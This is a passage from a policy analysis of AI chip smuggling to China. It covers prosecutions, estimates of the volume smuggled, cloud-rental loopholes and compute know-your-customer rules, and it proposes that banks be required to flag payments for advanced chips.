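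In the Super Micro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the first indictment, according to Epoch AI. The reason for the hold is not public. Investigators also have a recording of the scene with the hair dryer. After Lui's arrest in the Earthmade case, the FBI thanked private-sector partners without naming them. They might include a bank, but a chip supplier or a freight company is at least as likely.

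The lack of any mention of bank reports in the public case documents is weak evidence that banks filed none. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so investigators normally treat one as a lead, then obtain the underlying account records and cite those in court. The public documents could look the same even if banks had reported all five networks.

ALX allegedly operated for almost three years, and Hao Global paid out $53 million before the investigation became public. If their banks filed reports, those reports did not quickly stop the companies. The authorities may have failed to act on them, or may have let the payments continue so they could identify more of the network.

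Prosecutors did use payment records afterwards to link ALX, Janford and Hao Global to money from China, which made it harder to argue that the chips were for customers elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues write that investigators reconstructed the diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. The weapons cases followed much the same pattern.

### How much smuggling do the cases cover?

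The best estimate of the total comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in eight-bit operations per second. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. It excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

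Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then corrects for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

total smuggled = (alleged volume × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

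Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total smuggled would be 1.5 million if investigators and journalists have discovered a tenth of all smuggling, 600,000 if they have discovered a quarter, and fewer than 190,000 if they have discovered four-fifths. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total.

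The second method starts from the black market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers. It used a wide range for sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, because reporters had met both dealers with a few dozen chips and brokers with orders for thousands.

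The medians were about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Epoch AI ran simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, and averaged the two methods' results with more weight on the first. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent, because some of the same news reports and smuggled chips appear in both.

The new indictment may also affect the estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Super Micro case were different companies, so it counted both. Together they make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000. Epoch AI based its Megaspeed count on a gap of about 50,000 chips between the company's imports and the number Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres. If some of the missing chips are the same ones that prosecutors now describe, the first method counted them twice.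 Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, so the error may not be very large.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later projected 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. That projection built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

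In Epoch AI's figures, the ALX, Janford, Hao Global and Super Micro prosecutions cover about 145,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 per cent of the median estimate of total smuggling. The share could be as low as 9 per cent or as high as half, depending on the true total. The Earthmade case came too late for the April estimate and would add somewhat to it.

The 22 per cent figure is a high estimate because it is based on the assumption that everything in the Super Micro case went to China. If only the $510 million of servers that the first indictment traces to China arrived, and they contained the same mix of chips as the rest, the four cases would cover about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the median. Hao Global, the only company in the group that has pleaded guilty, accounts for 1,776 chips that are believed to have reached China.

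Researchers have found signs of other smuggling mainly in trade and procurement records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, though countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

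C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of contracts worth several million dollars each, with companies that had no credentials as suppliers. A bank handling the payment for one of these contracts would have seen a university buying equipment, but the chips appeared in public procurement records.

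## What if the buyer rents computing power instead of buying chips?

A company that rents AI chips leaves much less evidence than one that buys them. No goods cross a border to reach it, so there is no export declaration or freight company to check. The company sends its data over the internet to a data centre, perhaps on another continent, and downloads the trained model. Its bank sees a payment to a cloud provider, like those that companies of every kind make each month for websites, email and storage.

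Until recently the rental was usually legal too. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy, and even a bank that knew all about the arrangement would generally have had no violation to report. BIS now disputes the legality of some of these older arrangements, on grounds that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Under the American rule of November 2026, some large rentals to Chinese-headquartered companies now require a licence.

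### What a large training run costs to rent

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the size above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. It rents Nvidia H200s. Each can perform about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, half its eight-bit speed, and the training software might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Then

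chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × share achieved × 3,600)

which is 10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 70 million.

To finish in 90 days, the company needs roughly 32,500 chips running day and night. If we assume the provider charges $3 per chip-hour, the bill is about $210 million, or $70 million a month. At $2, it would be $140 million. Buying the same number of chips at the price Hao Global agreed to pay, about $23,000 each, would cost around $740 million.

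A bank would probably notice $70 million a month leaving the account of a small trading company. It would have much less reason to question the same payments from a large technology company, whose cloud bills are always high. A customer trying to avoid notice could also split the bill among 14 companies, each paying $5 million a month to one of several providers. Each payment would then look like the cloud bill of a medium-sized software firm. The bank would not know whether the money had rented AI chips or storage, or who had used them.

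A buyer can split its payments among several customer accounts more easily than it can split the training itself. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so they work best in the same building or over very fast links. If 14 customers of one provider were training a single model, the provider could see that their chips were connected, even if each customer used a different bank and the bills looked unrelated.

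### Bank-style checks for cloud customers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, before any such rental was illegal, that the US government require cloud providers to check their largest AI customers much as banks check theirs. The scheme would mainly cover big American providers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Egan and Heim left open whether it should also cover technology companies that use their own data centres.

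Providers would have to complete the checks before a customer crossed a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, a threshold that would have covered only a handful of projects. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could do the calculation above from their own invoices. The government would revise the threshold as training methods and risks changed.

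A provider would check a customer much as a bank does when a business opens an account. It would record the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered office and directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses, and compare all these details with government registers. The provider would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer would rent it on to anyone else. It would then watch for use that did not match the answers, for example if a customer said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

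Cloud providers would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government. The suggested signs include a place on a US restricted list, unclear funding, an owner with strong ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Providers could still serve some of the customers they reported. Egan and Heim wanted a licence requirement only for companies on the Entity List, because they thought a blanket ban on Chinese customers would take business from American cloud providers and push China to build its own supply.

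They also saw an advantage over chip controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can cut off a buyer in China who already has the chips.

Checks on a customer's owners have the same weakness here as at a bank, because a front company can name a stand-in as its owner. If the customer is a company formed in the United States, FinCEN no longer collects ownership records that could be compared with its answers.

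### What a provider knows that a bank doesn't

A cloud provider both sells the computing power and checks the customer, so it knows which chips the customer is using, how many, and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes providers suitable "regulatory intermediaries", private companies that help a government apply its rules to their customers. Banks do this for money-laundering rules, and airlines do it when they check passports.

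Under one proposal, compute providers would protect AI models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and in some cases refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules. Record-keeping and verification matter most for finding a hidden customer. Records would help even if nobody looked at them until later, just as payment records helped investigators of weapons purchases once they had a suspect.

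According to Heim and colleagues, providers can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot currently determine what data went into the training or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. Knowing the type and size of a job is enough to enforce a limit on compute, but not to show that a model is meant for weapons work. A rule that depended on purpose would therefore put cloud providers in much the same position as banks.

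The strongest argument for using providers is that they would have far fewer customers to examine than banks. Suppose 200 customers worldwide rent enough chips to cross a threshold, and five of them are hiding a barred owner. These numbers are invented, but they give a rate of one in 40, compared with the one in a million used earlier for bank payments, and compliance staff could examine all 200 customers by hand.

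### What has become law

The United States has adopted parts of these ideas, though not as one scheme.

| Measure | Effect on rented compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI (2023) | Would have made cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs | President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the rules for providers were final |
| Licensing rule of January 2026 | Makes licensed Chinese chip buyers check who uses the chips remotely | In force |
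| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to restricted chips | The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Two House members introduced it in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | In force, with 90 days for existing arrangements |

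The January rule requires more than a promise to check users. According to the Federal Register (2026), an applicant must list the remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. BIS can compare those names with its own lists before the chips leave the United States, which it cannot do with a bank's customers. But the rule only affects companies that apply for a licence, so it misses smugglers, and before November it also missed data centres in countries to which chip exports were unrestricted.

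The Remote Access Security Act would address the 2009 opinion by allowing the government to license remote use of controlled chips. It does not seem to have become law. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar were still describing cloud rental as a gap in existing controls when they introduced the Cloud Security Act in late June. Their bill would make reporting voluntary. Gottheimer said it would give American companies "the legal clarity they need" to report misuse. American banks have long had both a duty to report suspicions and legal protection when they do. The bill would bring cloud providers closer to that protection without imposing the duty.

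In November BIS used a rule on chips to control rentals, without waiting for Congress. The licence requirement for the chips now depends on who will use them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Treasury, which also runs FinCEN, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

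BIS's threshold limits the capacity available to these customers at any one time to 12 million TPP, while the one Egan and Heim proposed counts the total operations a customer has used. The 32,500 chips in the example come to about 510 million TPP, more than 40 times BIS's limit. A customer renting about 760 H200s, just below the limit, would pay only $1.7 million a month at the assumed price but would need more than ten years to finish the same run. A capacity limit therefore stops large, fast training runs fairly well, but it allows smaller ones, and a customer could rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated data centres.

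BIS anticipated some of this. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, as Morrison Foerster explains, and a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs a licence once it passes the limit. But the rule concerns chips that have left the United States, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, the kind of rental the Cloud Security Act's sponsors complained about.

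### What happened when the FATF looked beyond banks

In 2003 the FATF extended bank-style customer checks to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies, and in 2019 it set detailed requirements for crypto firms. These businesses often know things a bank doesn't. For example, a company-formation agent may have met the person who asked for a new trading company, while the bank sees only the owner named on the papers.

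A business's duties depend on what it is doing. A lawyer has to check a client when helping to buy property, manage money or create a company, but not when defending the client in court. Lawyers also don't have to report information protected by legal privilege. A compute threshold would similarly limit a provider's duties by exempting ordinary customers from these checks.

The results have been poor. The FATF found in its 2025 report on sanctions evasion that many of these businesses did not know their duties on proliferation financing. Some governments never imposed the duties properly. In 2016, 13 years after the extension, the FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the Recommendation on customer checks by lawyers and similar businesses.

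A few large cloud firms would almost certainly know their duties better than thousands of small law offices. They have compliance departments, and a regulator could meet with all of them at once. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light for this reason. By contrast, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to a figure they cite.

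But companies may know about a duty and still not comply with it. According to Egan and Heim, few American banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud provider would have a stronger reason than most banks to ignore a suspicious customer, because a customer spending $210 million in three months is worth far more to it than a trading company's account is worth to a bank. Fines would have to be large enough to deter a provider even when a contract of that size is at stake.

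Illegal rentals may also happen mostly outside the large providers. The Super Micro conspirators allegedly diverted some technology on behalf of Megaspeed, which is itself a cloud company. A barred customer would probably look for a small provider that needed the business and asked few questions. A scheme that covered only the best-known clouds could have excellent compliance and still miss most illegal rentals.

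### Privacy, resellers and providers abroad

Cloud companies' customers are most likely to object on privacy grounds. A developer's code and training data can be its most valuable property, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim reply that the provider does not need to look at the data. The order or bill normally shows the number of chips, how they are connected and the hours of use. This works well for a limit on quantity, but the November rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. To confirm that a Chinese social network is using rented chips only for recommendations, a provider may need to know more about the work than the bill shows.

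Resellers bring back the problem of the hidden buyer. If a provider rents 5,000 chips to a company in Indonesia that rents them on to others, the provider knows its own customer but not the people using the chips. Intermediary banks have the same difficulty with other banks' customers. Egan and Heim propose that the provider investigate these users where relevant, and the November rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Both approaches rely heavily on what the reseller chooses to reveal. A provider could require the right to audit the reseller's customer records, and exercise it if a reseller with very few known customers uses a lot of computing power.

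Customers may also split their purchases to stay under a threshold, as bank customers did when the United States began requiring reports of cash transactions over $10,000. Providers could catch some of this by sharing information about customers, but Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they recommend official guidance on what is allowed. Providers would need to share only the identities and chip-hours of their largest customers, much less than banks exchange in Singapore's COSMIC scheme.

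Providers outside the regime are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues say that success depends on many countries taking part, because AI developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. BIS addresses this by applying its rule to covered American chips anywhere, even inside a server built in another country, so a data centre in a country with no cloud regulation still needs a licence above the limit. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing of their chip purchases. These are formal penalties, which the FATF's grey list lacks, but a single government would decide on them without a process like the FATF's mutual evaluations.

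This gives BIS the most influence over providers that want to keep buying American chips legally. BIS has much less influence over a data centre full of smuggled chips, because the owner has already broken the law and is unlikely to apply for a licence to rent them out. A provider using Chinese-made chips could also ignore the loss of American supplies, though it might have less computing power to offer.

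## Could a bank duty modelled on the FATF standards work for AI chips?

Several people have suggested the FATF as a model for governing AI, but nearly all want to copy its reviews of countries. Very few have suggested that banks should look for payments for chips, and nobody seems to have worked out in detail how banks would do it.

### What people want to copy from the FATF

The most developed plan is for an International AI Organization, which Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether their laws met minimum standards for AI firms and data centres. It would probably also check whether their regulators achieved a set of defined outcomes, an idea that comes from the FATF's immediate outcomes. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains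 included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

The plan is tougher than the FATF in one respect. The effect of the FATF's lists depends on how banks react to them, whereas Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could be required to adopt the trade restrictions itself to be certified. A government that was lenient towards an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification. They concede that this version would be harder to launch and could fall apart if a country with a large market left.

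The plan gives banks no duties, but it recommends exploring a registry of who owns specialised AI hardware, with a unique number for each device. Any tracking of chips would therefore go through their owners.

Later writers make a similar choice. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a plan from the think tank SCSP, describes a forum under the G20 in which countries would review one another's AI regulators. Countries that fell short could expect companies to leave and investors to hesitate, which SCSP compares to the effects of Pakistan's grey-listing. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends the FATF as a model for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which sets voluntary guidelines for AI developers.

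More recently, Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, argued in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that finance is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Wagman credits the FATF with changing behaviour without decades of treaty ratification, partly because it gave duties to both governments and companies. But Wagman's own proposal places duties on states and AI companies, and banks appear only as the precedent.

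*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "freezing financial flows" among possible joint emergency measures, along with halting the deployment of a model. Such a freeze could stop a danger that governments had already identified, but it would not help them find a hidden buyer.

### Verification papers say little about payments

Researchers have written a good deal about how governments could verify an AI agreement, but they mostly leave banks out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in some detail. Only two include financial intelligence, while seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production.

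*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes close to proposing a bank duty. In two sentences, it suggests that governments could require financial institutions to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to known chip makers and compare financial data with customs records. As a precedent, it cites a bank's suspicious activity report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. This is weak evidence that the method would work for chips, because in a bribery case the payment itself is the crime, while a payment for smuggled chips may look like any other purchase. The paper names shell companies as the obvious way around the method.

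The other proposal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), says that a covert AI project might leave a "substantial money trail". It rates financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. However, all its ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They also seem to have intelligence agencies in mind rather than bank staff who file reports.

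*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification. None relies on banks, although one is national intelligence, which could presumably use bank records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends forensic accounting as one way to find hidden computing hardware.

This neglect may arise partly because these papers mostly deal with two governments checking on each other. Scher and Thiergart treat a well-resourced state as the main threat, and such a state might pay its own chip makers at home, where no foreign bank would see the money. In at least three of the smuggling cases, by contrast, the money passed through American banks.

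Another advantage of using banks is that they already check customers and report suspicions. The international proposals, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), depend on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip meters that record how much computing is done, that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. It is still unclear whether anyone can give banks enough information about the goods.

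### What a bank duty for chips could look like

The following design is meant to test the idea. It uses existing parts where possible, but no government or researcher has proposed it as a whole.

| Part | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National export controls and the US ban on knowingly financing an illegal export | An agreement that banks in all participating countries will check chip payments |
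| Barred buyers | The US Entity List and other national lists | A shared list of companies, owners and addresses |
| Trigger | Export-control classifications for advanced chips and servers | A bank duty that starts when one of these appears on an invoice or payment |
| Value threshold | A US record-keeping threshold of $3,000 for transfers | A threshold of about $370,000 per buyer per year |
| Product code | An optional field for the purpose of a payment | A code for advanced chips, together with a licence number |
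| Reports | Suspicious activity reports, with a US keyword for export-control evasion | A keyword for chips, and a duty to report in countries without one |
| Sharing across borders | Secure channels between financial intelligence units | Legal permission to use them for chip cases |
| Peer review | The FATF's method | A test of whether a country finds hidden chip buyers |

The legal basis is the hardest part politically. The FATF decides by consensus and China is a member, so it could not adopt a duty aimed at Chinese buyers if China objected. A group of countries could agree on the duty among themselves and review one another. The group would need to include the countries that sell the chips and the places where smugglers set up trading companies, such as Singapore and Malaysia. Alternatively, the United States and China could join an agreement that limits AI development, and banks in both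 countries would then have the duty. This seems far off, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the two governments at the head of the body that would run the agreement.

A shared list would catch only the buyers on it. To enforce the current American rules, a bank would also have to look for unlisted buyers with a Chinese parent company. Governments would have to add front companies soon after exposing them, or the list would become as outdated as the UN's North Korea list.

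The product code distinguishes this design from ordinary sanctions screening. The seller, who knows what the goods are, would put the code on the invoice, and the buyer's bank would copy it into the payment. American law already has suitable categories, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The ISO 20022 message format already lets a payer mark a payment as a salary or a purchase of goods, so adding a code for chips would be a modest technical change, though thousands of banks would have to update their software.

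A dishonest buyer could leave the code out, so the seller's bank would make its own check. The bank knows that its customer sells AI servers, and could ask about any large payment that arrived without a code. An honest seller would help because it would want its money. But if the seller was a reseller working with the smugglers, there might be no mention of chips in either the invoice or the payment, and the design would probably fail.

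The value threshold could start from the draft treaty, which would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. At the price Hao Global agreed to pay, about $23,000 per chip, 16 chips cost about $370,000. A university laboratory that bought one server with eight chips would stay below this. Banks would add up a buyer's payments over a year so that small orders would count too, but each bank would see only the payments from its own accounts.

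Banks would also need a way to check licences with BIS. BIS could run a service that showed only whether a licence number was valid for a particular buyer, seller and amount. The European Union has a similar service that lets anyone check whether a company's VAT number is valid.

Suppose a Malaysian company orders $30 million worth of AI servers from a reseller in Singapore. The invoice carries the product code and a licence number. The company's bank looks up the licence, checks that it matches the buyer, the seller and the amount, and checks the company's owners against the list. If it finds no problem, it sends the payment. If the licence names a different buyer, the bank holds the payment and asks for an explanation. If the bank is not convinced, it files a report with Malaysia's financial intelligence unit, which alerts its counterparts in Singapore and the United States.

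In this example the bank does not have to judge whether a company needs so many servers, or whether the model exceeds a performance limit, because the licensing office has already done that. But a company that had deceived the licensing office would have a valid licence, and the bank's check would make the deal look more trustworthy than it was.

### How many alerts would be right?

Searching among chip payments is far more promising than searching among all payments, because illicit purchases make up a larger share of them. Suppose banks can identify 10,000 payments a year for AI servers, of which 500 are illicit, and the monitoring system again catches 90 per cent of illicit payments. These numbers, like those in the earlier example with weapons parts, are only illustrative.

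| Situation | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks wrongly flag 1% of lawful chip payments | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Banks wrongly flag 10% of lawful chip payments | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Banks wrongly flag 1%, but four-fifths of the illicit payments carry no code | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Banks cannot tell chip payments from 10 million others, and wrongly flag 1% of them | 450 | about 100,000 | 0.4% |

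The first two results are much better than the one correct alert in 11,000 in the earlier example. Even the 1,400 alerts in the second row would be manageable. If each took two days to investigate, banks worldwide would need about 13 analysts in total.

All of this assumes that banks can tell which payments are for chips, and at present they mostly can't. Without that information, they can't separate chip payments from the rest of the 10 million payments, and only about one alert in 220 is correct. The product code accounts for almost all of the improvement.

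The third row may be the most realistic, because smugglers have more reason than anyone else to avoid the code. About half the alerts are still right, but the banks catch only 90 of the 500 illicit payments, or 18 per cent. A government that judged the scheme by the accuracy of its alerts might consider it a success, and would not notice the 410 payments the banks missed.

The assumption that 5 per cent of payments are illicit is within the range suggested by estimates of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a separate Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the average chip was about as powerful as an H100, about 3 per cent of the total was smuggled. Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a share between about 1.4 and 8 per cent. The share of payments could differ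 from the share of chips, since one payment may cover thousands of chips. If 1.4 per cent of payments were illicit and 1 per cent of lawful payments were wrongly flagged, 56 per cent of alerts would still be correct.

The false-alarm rate is more doubtful. Honest AI companies are often new, grow suddenly, raise money abroad and place very large orders, so a bank looking for unusual behaviour would flag many of them. A rate of 10 per cent seems more likely than 1 per cent unless banks can check licences.

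### How similar are chips and weapons parts?

AI chips come from far fewer manufacturers than machine parts do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. A few banks therefore receive the payments for most new AI chips, and their staff could learn what a normal sale looks like.

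Because a few companies sell nearly all the chips, governments could probably rely on those companies, rather than banks, to check customers at the first sale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), many chips then go through distributors such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics to smaller resellers scattered around the world. Export-control offices do not supervise most of these resellers closely, but nearly all of them need bank accounts, and every country has bank supervisors. A bank duty would therefore be most useful for monitoring these resellers, which are the hardest firms to reach in other ways.

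High chip prices also help banks spot suspicious purchases. The inverters in the FATF's Emirati case cost about $25,000 in total, roughly the price of one H100. A useful AI cluster costs millions, so a small company that buys one must receive and spend sums that stand out in its account. But a smuggler who makes a 20 per cent profit on a $50 million order has $10 million to pay for better paperwork and more plausible companies. Even a $50 million payment would not stand out in the accounts of a large cloud provider.

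The large legal market for chips is a bigger difficulty. Banks could respond by spending less time on buyers whose chips are already accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Suppose banks exempted those companies, and the remaining owners made 22 per cent of the payments, including all 500 illicit ones. The banks would then examine 2,200 payments. If they wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the lawful ones, they would raise only 170 false alerts, and 73 per cent of all alerts would be correct.

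Such an exemption would be risky, because it is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing who controls the owner. Megaspeed was a very large buyer, so it might have been on the list of exempt companies. Banks could exempt a buyer only after an authority had confirmed who owned it and where its chips were.

Fast resale creates another gap. A chip can be sold legally by its manufacturer and then resold twice within months. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for a later sale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable because "the law follows the goods", according to official guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, but investigators may need a foreign government's help to see the resellers' records.

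Each resale normally requires another payment, which gives the reseller's bank a chance to notice something suspicious that checks made only at the first sale would miss. But the second invoice might call the servers "office equipment", and second-hand chips would be easier to misdescribe than new ones because their price is less certain. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring dealers in advanced chips to register, as many countries require of crypto firms. A bank would then know which of its customers were supposed to use the product code. The system would not cover unregistered dealers, though a bank could report a customer that was plainly trading chips without a registration.

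The comparison with North Korea is weakest on the role of the buyer's own government. Few foreign companies accept North Korea's currency, so its agents have to gain access to foreign banks. A Chinese company can pay in renminbi through a large Chinese bank, and China has its own system for clearing cross-border renminbi payments. Beijing is also unlikely to punish a bank for financing imports of chips that Chinese industry wants.

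Two points partly answer this objection. First, the money usually has to leave China before it reaches the seller, so at least one foreign bank handles it, as in the ALX, Janford and Hao Global cases. Second, a foreign bank needs access to dollars, and the United States can threaten to withdraw that access, as it has done over Iran. Neither helps much if the foreign bank sees only the final transfer from a company in Malaysia. In that case a Chinese bank or the Malaysian company's bank has the important information, and one of them may not be allowed to share it.

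Foreign banks that comply because of this threat could also break Chinese law. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, so an international bank with branches in Shanghai and Singapore might have to choose which government to disobey. This conflict would largely disappear if China joined an agreement on AI. Chinese banks would then be covered by the same duty, but other countries would have to trust those banks to report purchases by the Chinese state itself.

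### Banks and the other ways of tracking chips

Governments could supplement bank checks by analysing customs data, keeping a registry of chips, verifying the chips' locations or asking sellers to check buyers.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank duties | Who paid, and sometimes who supplied the money | Before delivery if the buyer pays in advance, otherwise afterwards | Banks and financial intelligence units in several countries |
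| Checks by sellers | A suspicious buyer, owner or planned use | Before the sale | Chip companies, server builders and resellers |
| Customs data | Unexpected shipments, or gaps between two countries' records | At the border, or months later | Exporters and customs offices |
| Chip registry | Chips that are missing or have the wrong owner | At the next update or audit | Chip makers and every later owner |
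| Location verification | A chip in the wrong place | Almost at once, after installation | Chip companies and data centres |

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that governments could introduce in about a year. None uses bank records, although some use invoices and purchase orders. They rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective. These checks can reveal a hidden owner before a sale but do not show what happens afterwards. They rate export documents as weak evidence because smugglers can forge them. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but inspections are expensive and intrusive. Inspectors would also have to test that the servers work, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers.

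Location verification also gets a high rating. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. However, the method provides little information while a chip is in a box or a warehouse, and a smuggled chip may never reply.

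Scher and Thiergart expected that getting this ready would take two to four years from late 2024, while Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce a version in about one year. The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart consider a state that might physically extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, while Avellar and Grunewald consider export controls, where a method can be worthwhile if it merely makes smuggling more expensive.

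A registry depends on honest entries, though it sounds simpler than a bank duty and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore combines a register of what chip makers produce and sell with a separate record of who holds each chip afterwards. A smuggler would have to break this chain of records at some point, for instance by reporting a resale to a fake company. An auditor might accept that entry from the registry alone, but would be suspicious on seeing that no money had changed hands.

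A bank duty may have a cost advantage. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the $450 million the US administration requested for BIS for 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap, so the most practical methods rely on private companies, as a bank duty would. But an investigator would still have to read every useful report. BIS already has too few agents, and reports on a few hundred more suspicious buyers a year would add to their work.

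### Where payment records add something

Banks can mainly contribute information about who supplied the money. For example, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia might secretly front for a Chinese company. The seller has a plausible customer, the shipping papers are accurate, the registry has the right address, and the chips pass every location check because they never move. But if the owner has little money of its own, and $80 million arrives from a company in Shenzhen two weeks before the order, its bank has evidence that the other checks would miss. The money could still be a lawful advance from a cloud customer, so the bank would have to ask for the contract.

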